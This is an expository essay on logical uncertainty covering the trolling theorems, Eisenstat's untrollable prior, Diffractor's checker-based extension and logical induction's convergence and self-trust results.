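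| 20 more that halve | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% | about 1 in 2.1 million |
| 20 more that double | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | about 1 in 2.1 billion |

Every sentence on the list was provable, so a competent mathematician could have told the reasoner in advance that they were all true.

Before the troll's first step, the reasoner gives "x implies t" a probability of 75%. If it learns that the sentence is true, its belief in x will fall to 1/3. If it learns that the sentence is false, then x must be true and t false, so its belief in x will rise to 1. The average is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1/2, as the martingale property requires. But the rise to 1 cannot happen, because t is a theorem, while the troll can cause the fall whenever it likes. The same is true at every later step, so the limits correctly describe the reasoner's expectations but do not restrain its beliefs.

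Demski compares this with a result he had once heard described as an "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell" theorem. It concerns log-loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a reasoner gave to what happened. Any computable probability distribution used to predict mathematics must accumulate an unlimited penalty. With base-2 logarithms, the first thirty theorems in the table give the reasoner a penalty of about 11 units, and each further crossing adds another 10.

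A logically omniscient reasoner could not be manipulated this way, because it would learn nothing from the troll's proofs. Limited computation makes the manipulation possible, but a faster computer would not prevent it, since no machine can be omniscient about arithmetic.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show how far out of reach omniscience is. They consider probability functions that give every theorem of PA a probability of 1 and add up correctly over sentences that PA proves incompatible. No program can produce even a steadily improving lower bound on each probability in such a function. At best, a program can make successive guesses that eventually approach the right value but never reveal how close they are. They conclude that, for finite beings, "a miss here is as good as a mile". A reasoner using such a program would have no way of knowing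 whether its present belief was about to change completely.

Mercier and colleagues want a weaker kind of probability function that a program can calculate and that learns logic as it goes. They suggest requiring only that a reasoner be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. A propositionally coherent reasoner already meets this requirement. If their proposal is to keep propositional coherence and Bayes' rule, then Garrabrant's proof applies to it, and someone can mislead the resulting reasoner by choosing the order in which it learns logic.

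### Learning that a proof exists

Demski's main version concerns a reasoner that updates on "PA proves t" and not on t itself. The distinction came out of earlier work on how beliefs should respond to proofs. In earlier systems, a proof changed the probabilities through a separate procedure. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* says that "updating on an observed proof does not look like a Bayesian update". As a result, a proof found by the reasoner's own theorem-prover affected its beliefs differently from the same proof found by another computer, a problem Paul Christiano called the paradox of ignorance. Demski wanted a reasoner that would treat the two alike, as it should if it knows that both machines follow the same logic.

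In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* he constructed one, using a logic of provability called GLS. This logic contains the true general principles about what PA can prove, including "if PA proves p, then p", which PA itself cannot prove for every p. A program can determine what follows from what in GLS, so a computable reasoner can respect it completely. The probabilities come from a process that repeatedly draws a sentence at random and keeps it unless GLS shows that it conflicts with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is eventually kept. The construction left open whether the reasoner's beliefs would settle down as it learned of more and more proofs.

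The trolling theorem shows that a troll can drive such a reasoner's belief in x down or up by showing it true theorems. To lower it, the troll targets the reasoner's belief that PA does not refute x. It shows the reasoner that PA proves "x implies y", for a suitable theorem y. If PA refutes x, it proves that x implies anything, so the reasoner is certain in this case that such a proof exists. If PA does not refute x, the proof exists only if PA does not refute y either, since a refutation of y would then give a refutation of x. By the argument from inseparability, the troll can choose y so that the reasoner gives this a probability of at most one half. Seeing the proof therefore at least halves the odds that PA does not refute x. The reasoner trusts PA, so it cannot believe x more strongly than it believes that PA does not refute x. As the troll repeats this with new theorems, both beliefs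 fall towards zero. To raise belief in x, the troll does the same to "not x".

This reasoner has a little more protection than Garrabrant's. The troll can lower its belief in x only while it thinks that PA might refute x, and can raise it only while it thinks that PA might prove x. If the reasoner knows that PA will do neither, the method fails. For example, a reasoner that respects GLS is certain that PA is free of contradiction, and no theorem can change that. In the simpler version, the troll can manipulate the reasoner's belief in any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which is why Demski calls updating on theorems directly "a little worse".

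Demski proves that the reasoner cannot eventually recognise every undecidable sentence as undecidable, and so cannot become immune on all of them. Suppose that, for every sentence, the reasoner sooner or later ruled out either a proof or a refutation. A program could watch the reasoner and answer "no" when the reasoner ruled out a proof, and "yes" when it ruled out a refutation. The program would always halt, and it would never misclassify a theorem or an anti-theorem, because the reasoner never gives zero probability to a proof that exists. The program would therefore separate the theorems from the anti-theorems, which is impossible. So for some sentences the reasoner leaves both possibilities open for ever.

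Those sentences can oscillate forever. Demski starts with any stream of theorems the reasoner might be working through and inserts extra ones. In the nth round, the troll takes the first n vulnerable sentences, halves the odds of each at least n times and then doubles them at least n times. As n grows, belief in some of these sentences repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0 and then to 1, even though the reasoner still receives every theorem in the original stream.

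Demski answers the objection that beliefs about sentences that will never be settled don't matter by pointing out that the troll can also manipulate beliefs about sentences that will be settled later. Suppose x is the false claim that the trillionth digit of π is 9. Until the reasoner finishes calculating the digit, the troll can raise its belief in x to 99.9% and offer it a bet at matching odds. When the calculation ends, the reasoner's belief in x falls to zero and it loses the bet. A proof or refutation eventually corrects the reasoner's belief about any decidable sentence, but until then the troll can make that belief as wrong as it likes. The reasoner cannot work out how long it would be safe to wait, because no program can calculate, for every sentence, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, searching all proofs up to that limit would determine whether the sentence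 was a theorem.

### Whether a reasoner could mislead itself

Demski's main worry was that a reasoner might troll itself, even with no adversary, by looking for proofs in a bad order. For example, a mathematician trying to refute a conjecture x assumes that x is true and derives consequences, hoping to reach a contradiction. Each derivation proves a theorem of the form "x implies y", which lowers the odds of x for a reasoner that had not foreseen it. Weeks of failed attempts to refute x could therefore leave such a reasoner almost certain that x was false, whereas most mathematicians would regard those failures as mild support for x.

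Demski hoped that trolling might require more computing power than the reasoner had. If so, a reasoner could protect itself by using more computing power to judge theorems than to find them. He thought this unlikely, and a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, largely rules it out. The troll can go through all the theorems of PA in any fixed order and, for each theorem y, show the reasoner a proof of "x implies y", without having to search for theorems that the reasoner underestimates. Many of these proofs will barely change the odds of x, but together they drive belief in x to zero.

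The reason is that the product of the likelihood ratios is the probability the reasoner gave, assuming x, to all the theorems on the list together. If that product stayed above zero, the reasoner would give positive probability to complete, contradiction-free theories that contain x and everything PA proves, which no computable reasoner can do. A reasoner that already knows a theorem when the troll presents it has nothing to update on, so a fast enough reasoner can make an outside troll harmless. But it must have found the theorems itself, and the order in which it found them could have had the same effect.

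A reader of Demski's original post asked whether it would help if the theorem-prover, whenever it found "x implies y", immediately found "not x implies y" too. Belief would still move, but perhaps only within a narrow range. This works in the numerical example, where "x implies t" lowered belief in x from 1/2 to 1/3. Adding "not x implies t" proves t, since t then holds whether or not x does. If the reasoner had considered t irrelevant to x, the two theorems together leave a probability of 1/4 for x and 1/4 against it, so belief in x returns to 1/2. The troll succeeded because it proved only that x implies t when it could have proved t.

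Balance of this kind isn't enough in general, however, because the troll can follow the rule and still move the odds. Let y be the theorem "x implies t". Then "x implies y" is equivalent to "x implies t" and halves the odds as before. The balancing theorem is "not x implies that x implies t", which is true by logic alone. A propositionally coherent reasoner already knows it, so proving it leaves the odds unchanged. To limit the swings, a rule would have to restrict which theorems the prover picks, not just require matching pairs.

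The argument about complete theories also shows why it is hard to find such a rule. As the theorems accumulate, the probabilities that the reasoner originally gave to "x, and all these theorems" and "not x, and all these theorems" both shrink towards zero. Its belief in x depends on the ratio between them, and the order of the theorems affects which is larger at any moment. Some orders might make the ratio settle, but when Demski wrote the follow-up, nobody had shown that any order would.

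Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, attribute the problem to the reasoner's hypotheses. Every computable prior disagrees somewhere with PA, so a reasoner who updates on theorems is choosing among hypotheses that are all wrong, and each new theorem may favour a different one. They write that its beliefs "wildly oscillate rather than approaching reasonable estimates". This claim is stronger than the theorem, which proves only that a badly chosen order can cause endless oscillation. They also observe that human mathematicians have no special difficulty with mathematical uncertainty. If so, either people meet theorems in a fairly harmless order, or they do not respond to them as the theorem assumes.

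One option is to change what the reasoner updates on. In *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), Sam Eisenstat's prior avoids unlimited swings by treating each theorem as a sentence the environment has chosen to state. Demski came to doubt other assumptions within weeks of proving the theorem. He had wanted the reasoner to approve in advance of how it would reason once it had a proof of x. But he had made it update on "PA proves x", and a reasoner can imagine having what it takes to be a proof of x even though PA does not prove x. Respecting GLS did not remove this mismatch, and it meant giving up almost every other property that researchers wanted from beliefs about mathematics.

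By June 2016 he also thought he had overestimated the need for Bayes' rule. He had insisted on it because a reasoner that expected to respond to proofs in any other way would seem to have a motive to alter itself beforehand. But a reasoner can trust its future beliefs without being able to derive them from its present ones. If it learns only that it will later give x a probability of 0.9, it can adopt 0.9 now. That is enough for it to approve of the plans it will later make, which removes the motive to alter itself. Such trust requires Bayes' rule only if the reasoner can foresee exactly how it will react to each proof. A reasoner with limited computing power usually cannot, because its later self will have done calculations that it has not.

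The doubts about GLS do not weaken Garrabrant's version of the theorem, which does not use that logic. The doubt about Bayes' rule affects both versions, because both proofs apply the rule at every step. A reasoner that responded to "x implies t" in some other way would not have to halve its odds.

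## A prior that cannot be driven arbitrarily high or low

A reasoner can keep Bayes' rule and still avoid halving its odds on "x implies t" if it changes what it treats as the evidence. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski recalls that someone suggested something like this, using the example of a ball pit, when he discussed the theorem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. If someone hands you balls from the pit at random, you can use their colours to estimate the colours of the rest, but you should draw different conclusions if the person chooses which balls to hand over. The same applies to theorems, which also come from a source that chooses which ones to show.

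Demski didn't have a good way to model the source. Sam Eisenstat found one, which Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. When Eisenstat's reasoner sees a proof of t, it updates on "the n-th sentence shown is t". Demski's and Garrabrant's reasoners had updated on t or on the existence of its proof.

### A lottery of sentences

The prior comes from an imaginary lottery. Every sentence has a positive weight, written μ, and all the weights add up to 1. For example, Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, halves the weight for each extra unit of length. The lottery then builds an endless list:

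1. Draw a sentence at random, according to the weights.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences already on the list, counting only contradictions that depend on "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". Otherwise add it to the list.
3. Repeat.

The reasoner's prior for x is the chance that x ever appears on the list. Either x or its negation must eventually appear. While both are possible, every draw has the same minimum chance of producing one of them. Once one has been ruled out, the other can never be rejected and will eventually appear.

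*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) had proposed the same lottery with a stricter second step, which discarded any sentence that could be proved to contradict the list, however long the proof. No program can carry out that step, because no general method can confirm that a list is free of contradiction. A program can only approach the right probabilities, with an error of unknown size. Eisenstat's weaker check always finishes. If x and its negation each have a weight of 0.01, every draw has at least a 2% chance of settling x, so the chance of settling it within 228 draws is more than 99%. A program can therefore calculate the reasoner's belief to any accuracy and know how large its error could be.

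Eisenstat's main innovation was to treat the list as the sequence of sentences that the world will show the reasoner. When each theorem arrives, the reasoner updates on its being the next sentence on the list. After n theorems, the reasoner's belief in x is the chance that x appears if the lottery continues from those n sentences.

### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose that x is unsettled, meaning that the sentences seen so far neither imply x nor contradict it by "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" alone. The next sentence on the list could then be x. The chance of this is at least μ(x), since discarding other sentences can only increase it. Once x is on the list it stays there, so the reasoner's belief in x must be at least μ(x). The same argument gives "not x" a probability of at least μ(not x). Therefore

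μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x)

These limits don't depend on which theorems the reasoner has seen or in what order, so no troll can push belief past them while x is unsettled. If both weights are 0.01, belief stays between 1% and 99%. Starting from even odds, a troll could halve the odds six times, to 1 to 64, but a seventh halving would take them below the floor of 1 to 99. If both weights are one in a billion, belief stays between 0.0000001% and 99.9999999%, and the troll could halve the odds at most 29 times.

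This reasoner uses Bayes' rule, and its prior meets all the conditions in Garrabrant's version of the trolling theorem. It avoids the theorem's conclusion because it updates on the event that "x implies t" is the next sentence shown, not just on the sentence itself. If x is false, "x implies t" is certain to be true, but it is not certain to be shown next, because infinitely many other sentences could be shown instead. Seeing it next is improbable whether x is true or false, and the ratio of the two probabilities depends on how the lottery would continue.

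Hahn and the other workshop participants already wanted a floor like this, which they hoped would stop a prior from dismissing statements that might turn out to be true. Eisenstat's lottery has the floor before any evidence arrives, however the reasoner later updates. A troll could push the reasoner's belief below the floor if it updated on bare theorems, but updating on the position of each sentence keeps the floor in place after every theorem.

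The effect of "x implies t" now depends on whether x or t has more weight. Suppose the reasoner starts at 50% on each and considers them unrelated. If x and its negation are far heavier than t and every sentence that mentions t, the lottery will almost certainly settle x first. Belief in x then stays near 50%, while belief in t rises to about 75%. If t is heavier, the lottery settles t first. Half the time it draws "not t", which rules out x, so belief in x falls to about 25%. A reasoner updating on the bare theorem would have lowered it only to 1/3. Individual steps can be just as large as before, but the troll needs theorems with enough weight to change belief in x by much, and it has a limited supply of them.

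### Why belief settles

Belief also converges because the supply of heavy sentences is limited. A reader's comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician* proves the main step more clearly than the post does. For any small tolerance ε, we can choose a finite set Φ of sentences that includes x and has a total weight of more than 1 − μ(x) × ε/2, by adding the heaviest sentences one by one until the total is large enough.

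Each draw produces x with probability μ(x) and a sentence outside Φ with a probability of less than μ(x) × ε/2. The chance that x comes up before any outside sentence is therefore more than

μ(x) / (μ(x) + μ(x) × ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε/2) > 1 − ε/2

For example, if μ(x) is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, the sentences outside Φ together weigh less than 0.0001, so x comes up before any of them more than 99% of the time. When that happens, either x joins the list or the list has already ruled it out. Either way, x is settled using only sentences in Φ and those the reasoner has already seen.

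Because Φ is finite, its sentences can be marked true or false in only finitely many ways. Each theorem the reasoner sees may permanently rule out some of these combinations, so eventually no more can be ruled out. From then on, the part of the lottery inside Φ works the same way whatever the reasoner sees, and later theorems cannot change its belief in x by as much as ε/2, or one percentage point in the example. The same argument works for any positive ε, so belief in x converges.

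The order of the theorems does not affect the limit. Each combination that disappears is ruled out by some finite group of sentences, and it disappears once the last of them arrives. Two sources that eventually show the same sentences therefore lead the reasoner to the same final beliefs. If they show every theorem of PA, the reasoner's belief in each theorem reaches 1, and its belief in an undecidable sentence settles somewhere between the floor and the ceiling. A source that withholds some theorems forever may lead it to a different limit.

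Eisenstat's reasoner can calculate its present belief in x accurately, but it can't tell how close that belief is to its final value. If a program could always identify when the last combination disappears, it could wait until then and determine which sentences in Φ were theorems. Since Φ can include any sentence, this would be a general test for theorems, which is impossible. If the source shows every theorem of PA, no program can calculate the final beliefs to a known accuracy either, because it could then separate the theorems from the anti-theorems, which is also impossible.

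### Sentences with little weight

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists the prior as a Bayesian solution to one of the basic problems that had led researchers to develop non-Bayesian tools. But MIRI rated the year's progress in that area as "limited", after predicting "modest" progress. The prior prevents endless swings, but for most sentences it does much less to prevent large ones.

The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. If every sentence weighs the same as its negation, these weights can keep belief between 1% and 99% on at most 50 questions. Only finitely many sentences can have any given floor above zero. Under Hahn's weights, with length measured in bits, a 30-bit sentence weighs about one in a billion. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, so almost any conjecture that interests a mathematician would have a floor too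 low to matter.

A troll can still move belief a long way within these limits. Let x be a light sentence, and take ten unrelated theorems, each much heavier than x and all the sentences that mention x. Suppose the reasoner gives x and each of the ten theorems a probability of 50%. The troll shows it that x implies each theorem. Now x can be true only if the lottery draws all ten theorems and none of their negations, so belief in x falls to about ½ × 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 2,048. The troll then shows the reasoner the ten theorems themselves. The implications no longer count against x, and belief returns to about 50%. The troll can then raise belief to about 99.95% by taking ten new theorems and showing, for each one, that if the theorem is false, then x is true.

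These swings must eventually stop, because each one uses up theorems whose weight is large compared with that of x. A reasoner that updates on bare theorems has no such protection. A designer could also give extra weight to the questions that matter most. But arithmetic contains infinite families of very similar sentences, such as the claims that 4, 6, 8 and so on are each the sum of two primes. Any choice of weights must protect a few members of such a family far better than the rest, even if there is no mathematical reason to treat them differently.

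### A lottery that never changes

The reasoner never learns that its source is selective. If a troll shows it a thousand sentences in a row that begin "x implies", it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from the lottery. It also expects to see every question settled, including undecidable ones. Suppose x and its negation each weigh 0.01. At the start, the reasoner assigns a probability of less than two in a billion to seeing a thousand sentences that leave x unsettled. If this happens anyway, it still assigns a probability of at least 2% to seeing x or "not x" next.

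This means that the reasoner cannot discount one-sided evidence the way the person with the ball pit would. The floor, the ceiling and the convergence proof still hold, because none of them depends on the real source being random. Replacing the lottery with a realistic model of the source is not straightforward, and an impossibility result limits what a computable reasoner can do even when the source is an honest speaker.

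The lottery also handles statistical evidence badly. Paul Christiano noticed this fault in Demski's 2012 prior, and Hahn describes it using an example with 10¹⁰⁰ claims, though the arithmetic is the same for 100. Suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90 of 100 otherwise unrelated claims are true. It should be about 90% confident in each. But the lottery tends to draw the shorter claims first, and it treats each one as a fair coin flip until ten have come out false, which takes about twenty draws. All the remaining claims must then be true, so the reasoner ends up about 50% confident in the shortest claims and almost certain of the longest. Eisenstat's lottery draws sentences in the same way, so it has the same fault.

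The calculations are also impractical. Checking whether a new sentence contradicts the list is the satisfiability problem, and every known method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case. One hundred component statements have more than 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. If x and its negation each have a weight of one in a billion, it could take about 2.3 billion draws to be 99% sure of settling x, and each draw needs its own check. Eisenstat's result shows that a computable Bayesian can avoid endless swings, but it does not provide a method that anyone could run on serious mathematics.

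### Learning which rules the theorems follow

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), a researcher using the name Diffractor tried to make the prior learn from patterns, to recover an advantage of an earlier prior by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague. The earlier prior, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts or rejects the whole list at once. The prior can therefore give positive probability to all the axioms of PA together, which are infinite in number because induction needs a separate axiom for each property. A reasoner can also check many of the sentences a program prints and become more confident in the rest.

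But no program can carry out this process, because it would have to determine whether an infinite list ever leads to a contradiction. Even if no list did, a program might print x later than any deadline we set, so there would be no time by which x was almost sure to be settled. Eisenstat's prior is computable because it has such a time.

Diffractor replaced the programs that print lists with programs that check them. A checker reads the sentences so far and accepts or rejects them within a fixed time. One checker might reject any list with a propositional contradiction. Another might reject any list that contains both "program T prints y" and "not y", which amounts to trusting T. The new lottery keeps a pool of checkers and repeats three steps:

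1. Draw a random checker and add it to the pool if it accepts the list so far within the time limit.
2. Draw a sentence y and run every checker on the list with y added and on the list with "not y" added. Remove any checker that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Choose between y and "not y" in proportion to the weight of the checkers that accept only that one, and add the winner to the list. Remove the checkers that accepted only the loser.

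The reasoner can now learn from the theorems it sees. If they always follow some rule, a checker for that rule survives every round, while any checker that gives a different answer on a theorem is eliminated when that theorem arrives. The weight of the checkers that could still differ shrinks towards zero, so the rule increasingly influences the reasoner's predictions. The extension also lets the reasoner be uncertain about long puzzles built from "and", "or" and "not", whereas Eisenstat's reasoner has to know the answers at once, which no person can do.

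Diffractor put most of the claimed benefits under the heading "handwaving", and soon found a problem with one of them. Diffractor had hoped that the reasoner could replace the full check for propositional contradictions by learning a rule that takes less computation. The rule forbids a list from containing y together with some premises and the statement that those premises imply "not y". But if some premises on the list imply "not y" and others imply y, adding either y or "not y" breaks the rule, and the second step removes the rule's checker. A reasoner that looks far enough ahead is therefore almost certain that the rule will one day stop applying, even if it has always held so far. Diffractor proposed letting the lottery stop at such dead ends and adjusting the probabilities to compensate, but had not yet written up the proof that a program could still calculate them.

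Learning also removes the lower limit on the reasoner's belief in y. If nearly all the weight in the third step supports "not y", that belief can fall far below μ(y), and Diffractor does not offer another limit. Some checkers may also respond to the order of the sentences, so Eisenstat's proof that order does not affect the final beliefs no longer applies. A troll could therefore try to teach the reasoner a false rule by showing it only theorems that fit the rule.

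## Giving up Bayes' rule: logical induction and knowledge of one's own updates

Eisenstat's prior keeps Bayes' rule but changes what counts as evidence. Two years earlier, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues had given up the rule in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their reasoner has no formula for responding to a proof. Instead, it outputs a new set of probabilities every day. It is a logical inductor if no betting strategy that runs in a reasonable time can win unlimited money against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

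The logical induction criterion weakens the usual Dutch book standard, which only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet. A logical inductor can lose some money to a better-informed bookmaker, but it cannot keep losing forever to a bookmaker with limited computing time.

### A market in sentences

A theorem-prover publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, a market sets a price for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 represents a belief of 70%. Traders are programs that read all the prices so far and buy or sell shares at current prices. A trader's running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

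On a given day, a trader's shares have a possible value for each way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far, judged only by the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". The trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed figure but grow without limit over time. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, every share it buys for 50 cents is immediately worth $1.

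Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "x or y" but proves neither x nor y. Ten shares of x at 20 cents and ten of y at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem-prover publishes "x or y", at least one is true in every remaining case, so the twenty shares are worth at least $10. Bets on such sentences never pay out, but traders can still exploit inconsistent prices because a combination of shares can have a guaranteed value even if no single share does.

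Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable order of theorems, some program produces prices that no such trader can exploit. The program combines the traders into one large trader, adding one more each day and giving later ones less weight. It scales down any trade that could take a trader over its budget. There is no way to tell in advance how large a budget each trader needs, so the program includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, again with decreasing weights. Together, the copies can lose at most $2, so if any one trader could win without limit, the combined trader would too.

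The program then looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Suppose the price of every sentence this trader would buy is raised slightly, and the price of every sentence it would sell is lowered slightly. Because traders must respond to prices continuously, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The program finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, or at most $1 in total.

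A new theorem affects the price of x only through the trades it makes attractive. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this way of updating "is not very transparent", and they leave room for a more principled account of how one belief should respond to another.

### Why the price settles

Suppose the price of x kept falling below 0.3 and rising above 0.7 forever. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 0.3 and sell it when the price next passed 0.7, gaining at least 40 cents each time. Because the trader never owns more than one share, it can never be more than 30 cents down, while its profit grows without limit. The strategy takes very little computing, so a market with such a price is not a logical inductor. The same argument works for every other pair of thresholds, so a logical inductor's price for every sentence must converge.

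A trader that acted abruptly at 0.3 would break the continuity rule. It can instead buy its share gradually as the price falls from 0.35 to 0.3, and sell it gradually as the price rises from 0.65 to 0.7. It still gains at least 30 cents on each share.

Doob's inequality relies on the same trading strategy. For an exact Bayesian, it limits the expected number of rises from 0.3 to 0.7 to three-quarters. But that expectation is an average weighted by the reasoner's own probabilities, so it doesn't limit what a troll can do. The result for logical inductors applies to the prices that actually occur, which cross the band between 0.3 and 0.7 only finitely often. However, it doesn't bound the number of crossings, so a logical inductor may cross the band a million times before its price settles.

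Prices converge whatever order the proofs arrive in, provided that some program generates the order. This covers a troll that watches the prices and picks the next theorem accordingly, as long as the troll is a program. Each day's prices depend only on the theorems published so far, so the troll and the market together produce another computable list. If that list eventually includes every theorem of PA, the price of each theorem tends to 1, the price of each anti-theorem tends to 0, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. Eisenstat's prior also guarantees that an undecidable sentence ends up with the same final price under any two orders, which the theorems about logical induction do not guarantee.

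Demski's troll relied on finding theorems that the reasoner thought improbable given x. Logical inductors learn to resist the simplest versions of this. For any list of theorems that a program can write out quickly, the probability of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if its proof is too long for anyone to have found by then. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. They also prove that the probabilities conditional on an undecidable sentence x form a logical inductor for PA with x as an extra axiom. The probability of the nth theorem given x therefore also tends to 1, and theorems from such a list eventually stop being surprising enough to halve the odds. A troll with much more computing time could search further ahead for theorems whose probabilities are still too low, but even that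 troll cannot keep the probability of x swinging across a fixed band for ever.

The trolling argument also depended on the fact that a computable prior gives probability zero to the theorems of PA all being true together. A logical inductor's final prices, however, give positive probability to the axioms of any consistent theory all being true together, provided that a program can list those axioms. This does not contradict the earlier result, because a program can calculate each day's prices but not the final prices they approach.

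### Undecidable sentences and the long wait

Convergence alone would allow the price of a sentence to settle at 0 or 1 even if PA never decides it. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with another trader. Suppose the price of x tended to zero even though PA does not refute x. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents when the price fell below 0.50, then 25 cents when it fell below 0.25, and so on, getting at least one share each time. Because PA never refutes x, the shares could always turn out to be worth $1 each. The trader's possible gains would be unlimited, while its total spending would never exceed $1. The same strategy applied to "not x" prevents the price of x from tending to 1 unless PA proves x.

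The final price also has a floor that depends on how complicated the sentence is. If k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and PA does not refute x, then the final price of x is at least

C × 2⁻ᵏ

where C is a positive constant for that inductor. Like the weights in Eisenstat's lottery, this floor becomes tiny for complicated sentences. It is also weaker in an important way. Eisenstat's floor holds at every moment while x is unsettled, whereas this one applies only in the limit.

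The claim that PA is free of contradiction is an example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's belief on day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows. Yet its belief that no proof of any length leads to one settles below 1. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that belief in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more of its cases, and a logical inductor does not meet that requirement when the claim is undecidable. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can always meet it and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

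None of these results limits how much belief can swing before it settles. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. A Bayesian could never recover from this, but a logical inductor can have new prices on day 24. By the same theorem, a market that moved x from 0 to 1 and back every day for a million days could also qualify. The program they construct may behave much better, but the definition of a logical inductor does not require it to.

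There is also no program that can calculate, for every sentence, how long to wait until the price stays close to its final value. As with Eisenstat's prior, such a program could separate the theorems from the anti-theorems, which no program can do. The same limit applies to any computable method that ends up certain that every theorem is true and every anti-theorem is false.

The running time is also a problem. To find each day's prices, the program goes through possible sets of prices one by one and checks each set against every relevant combination of true and false for the sentences the combined trader might trade. Thirty sentences can have more than a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

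### Predicting one's own beliefs

An exact Bayesian knows its expected future belief without calculating it, because it equals its present belief. Calculating it directly could take a very long time. With thirty yes-or-no results still to come, the Bayesian would have to take a weighted average of the posteriors from more than a billion possible sequences of results. It can skip this calculation only because its probabilities are perfectly consistent with one another.

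A limited reasoner's probabilities may not obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a logical inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, and assigns probability 0.12 to "x and y" but only 0.01 to y. Dividing the first by the second, as the usual formula requires, gives x a probability of 1,200% given y. With numbers like these, the average of the reasoner's possible future beliefs could be almost anything.

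The reasoner can't look ahead either. If it changes its mind only by thinking, its belief next month is the result of a calculation, and in general the way to find that result is to do the whole calculation now. A reasoner able to do that now would already have next month's belief.

Logical inductors can still learn about their own prices the way they learn about other long calculations, by noticing patterns. Since the market is a program, PA can express sentences such as "the price of x on day 1,000 is above 0.7", and the market sets prices for these sentences too. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about such sentences, each concerning a list of sentences x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on that a program can write out quickly.

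The introspection theorem is about present beliefs. For example, a claim on day n might be that today's price for xₙ is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the price is inside this range by a sufficient margin, the market's belief in the claim tends to 1 as n grows, and if the price is outside by a sufficient margin, the belief tends to 0. The required margin also shrinks to zero. But the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a particular sentence on a particular day, because the market may not yet have learned how the claim relates to its own prices.

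The margin matters because some sentences refer to their own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.8. Traders should then buy it at any price below 0.8, where it is true, and sell it at 0.8 or above, where it is false. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's prices for such sentences approach 0.8 instead of swinging forever, and get so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 0.8 the price will fall on.

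The theorem on expected future beliefs is an approximate version of the martingale property. As n grows, the price of xₙ on day n approaches the price that the market expects xₙ to have on a later day, even if that day is as far off as day 2ⁿ, well beyond what the market could simulate. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* explains why a lasting difference between the two would cost the reasoner money. Suppose it prices x at 0.60 today but expects a price of 0.70 tomorrow. A bookmaker buys a share of x from it for 60 cents and sells it, for 70 cents, a certificate that pays tomorrow's price. The next day, the bookmaker pays out on the certificate and sells the share back for the same amount, keeping a profit of 10 cents whatever the price is.

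A reasoner can therefore have the right average expectation without knowing which way its belief will move. The theorem does not limit the size of the move, since a belief of 0.5 that is about to become 0 or 1 has the right average. It also does not support the exact limits on swings that Davis and Doob proved, because its two sides are only approximately equal and small errors can build up over many steps.

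The self-trust theorem says, roughly, that a reasoner who learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of x should be at least 95% sure of x now. To state this more carefully, let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price of xₙ is p or less, rises gradually just above p, and is 1 for every higher price. Let vₙ be 1 if xₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, for large n and up to a vanishing error,

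expected value of (vₙ × w) ≥ p × expected value of w

The gradual weight again handles self-reference. Let xₙ be the sentence "the price of xₙ on the later day will be below 0.5". If the reasoner learned that this price would be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that xₙ is false, not trust its later self and give xₙ a probability of at least 50%. With a gradual weight, it learns only roughly what the price will be, so it can reasonably trust its later self.

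The theorem describes the reasoner's confidence in its later beliefs but does not show that those beliefs will be accurate by any particular day. It also assumes that the reasoner can describe its future self as a program, including the process that supplies it with theorems. If a stranger supplies them, the reasoner would need to know the stranger's program in order to write that description. The result therefore gives it no reason to trust beliefs that a troll will lead it to hold.

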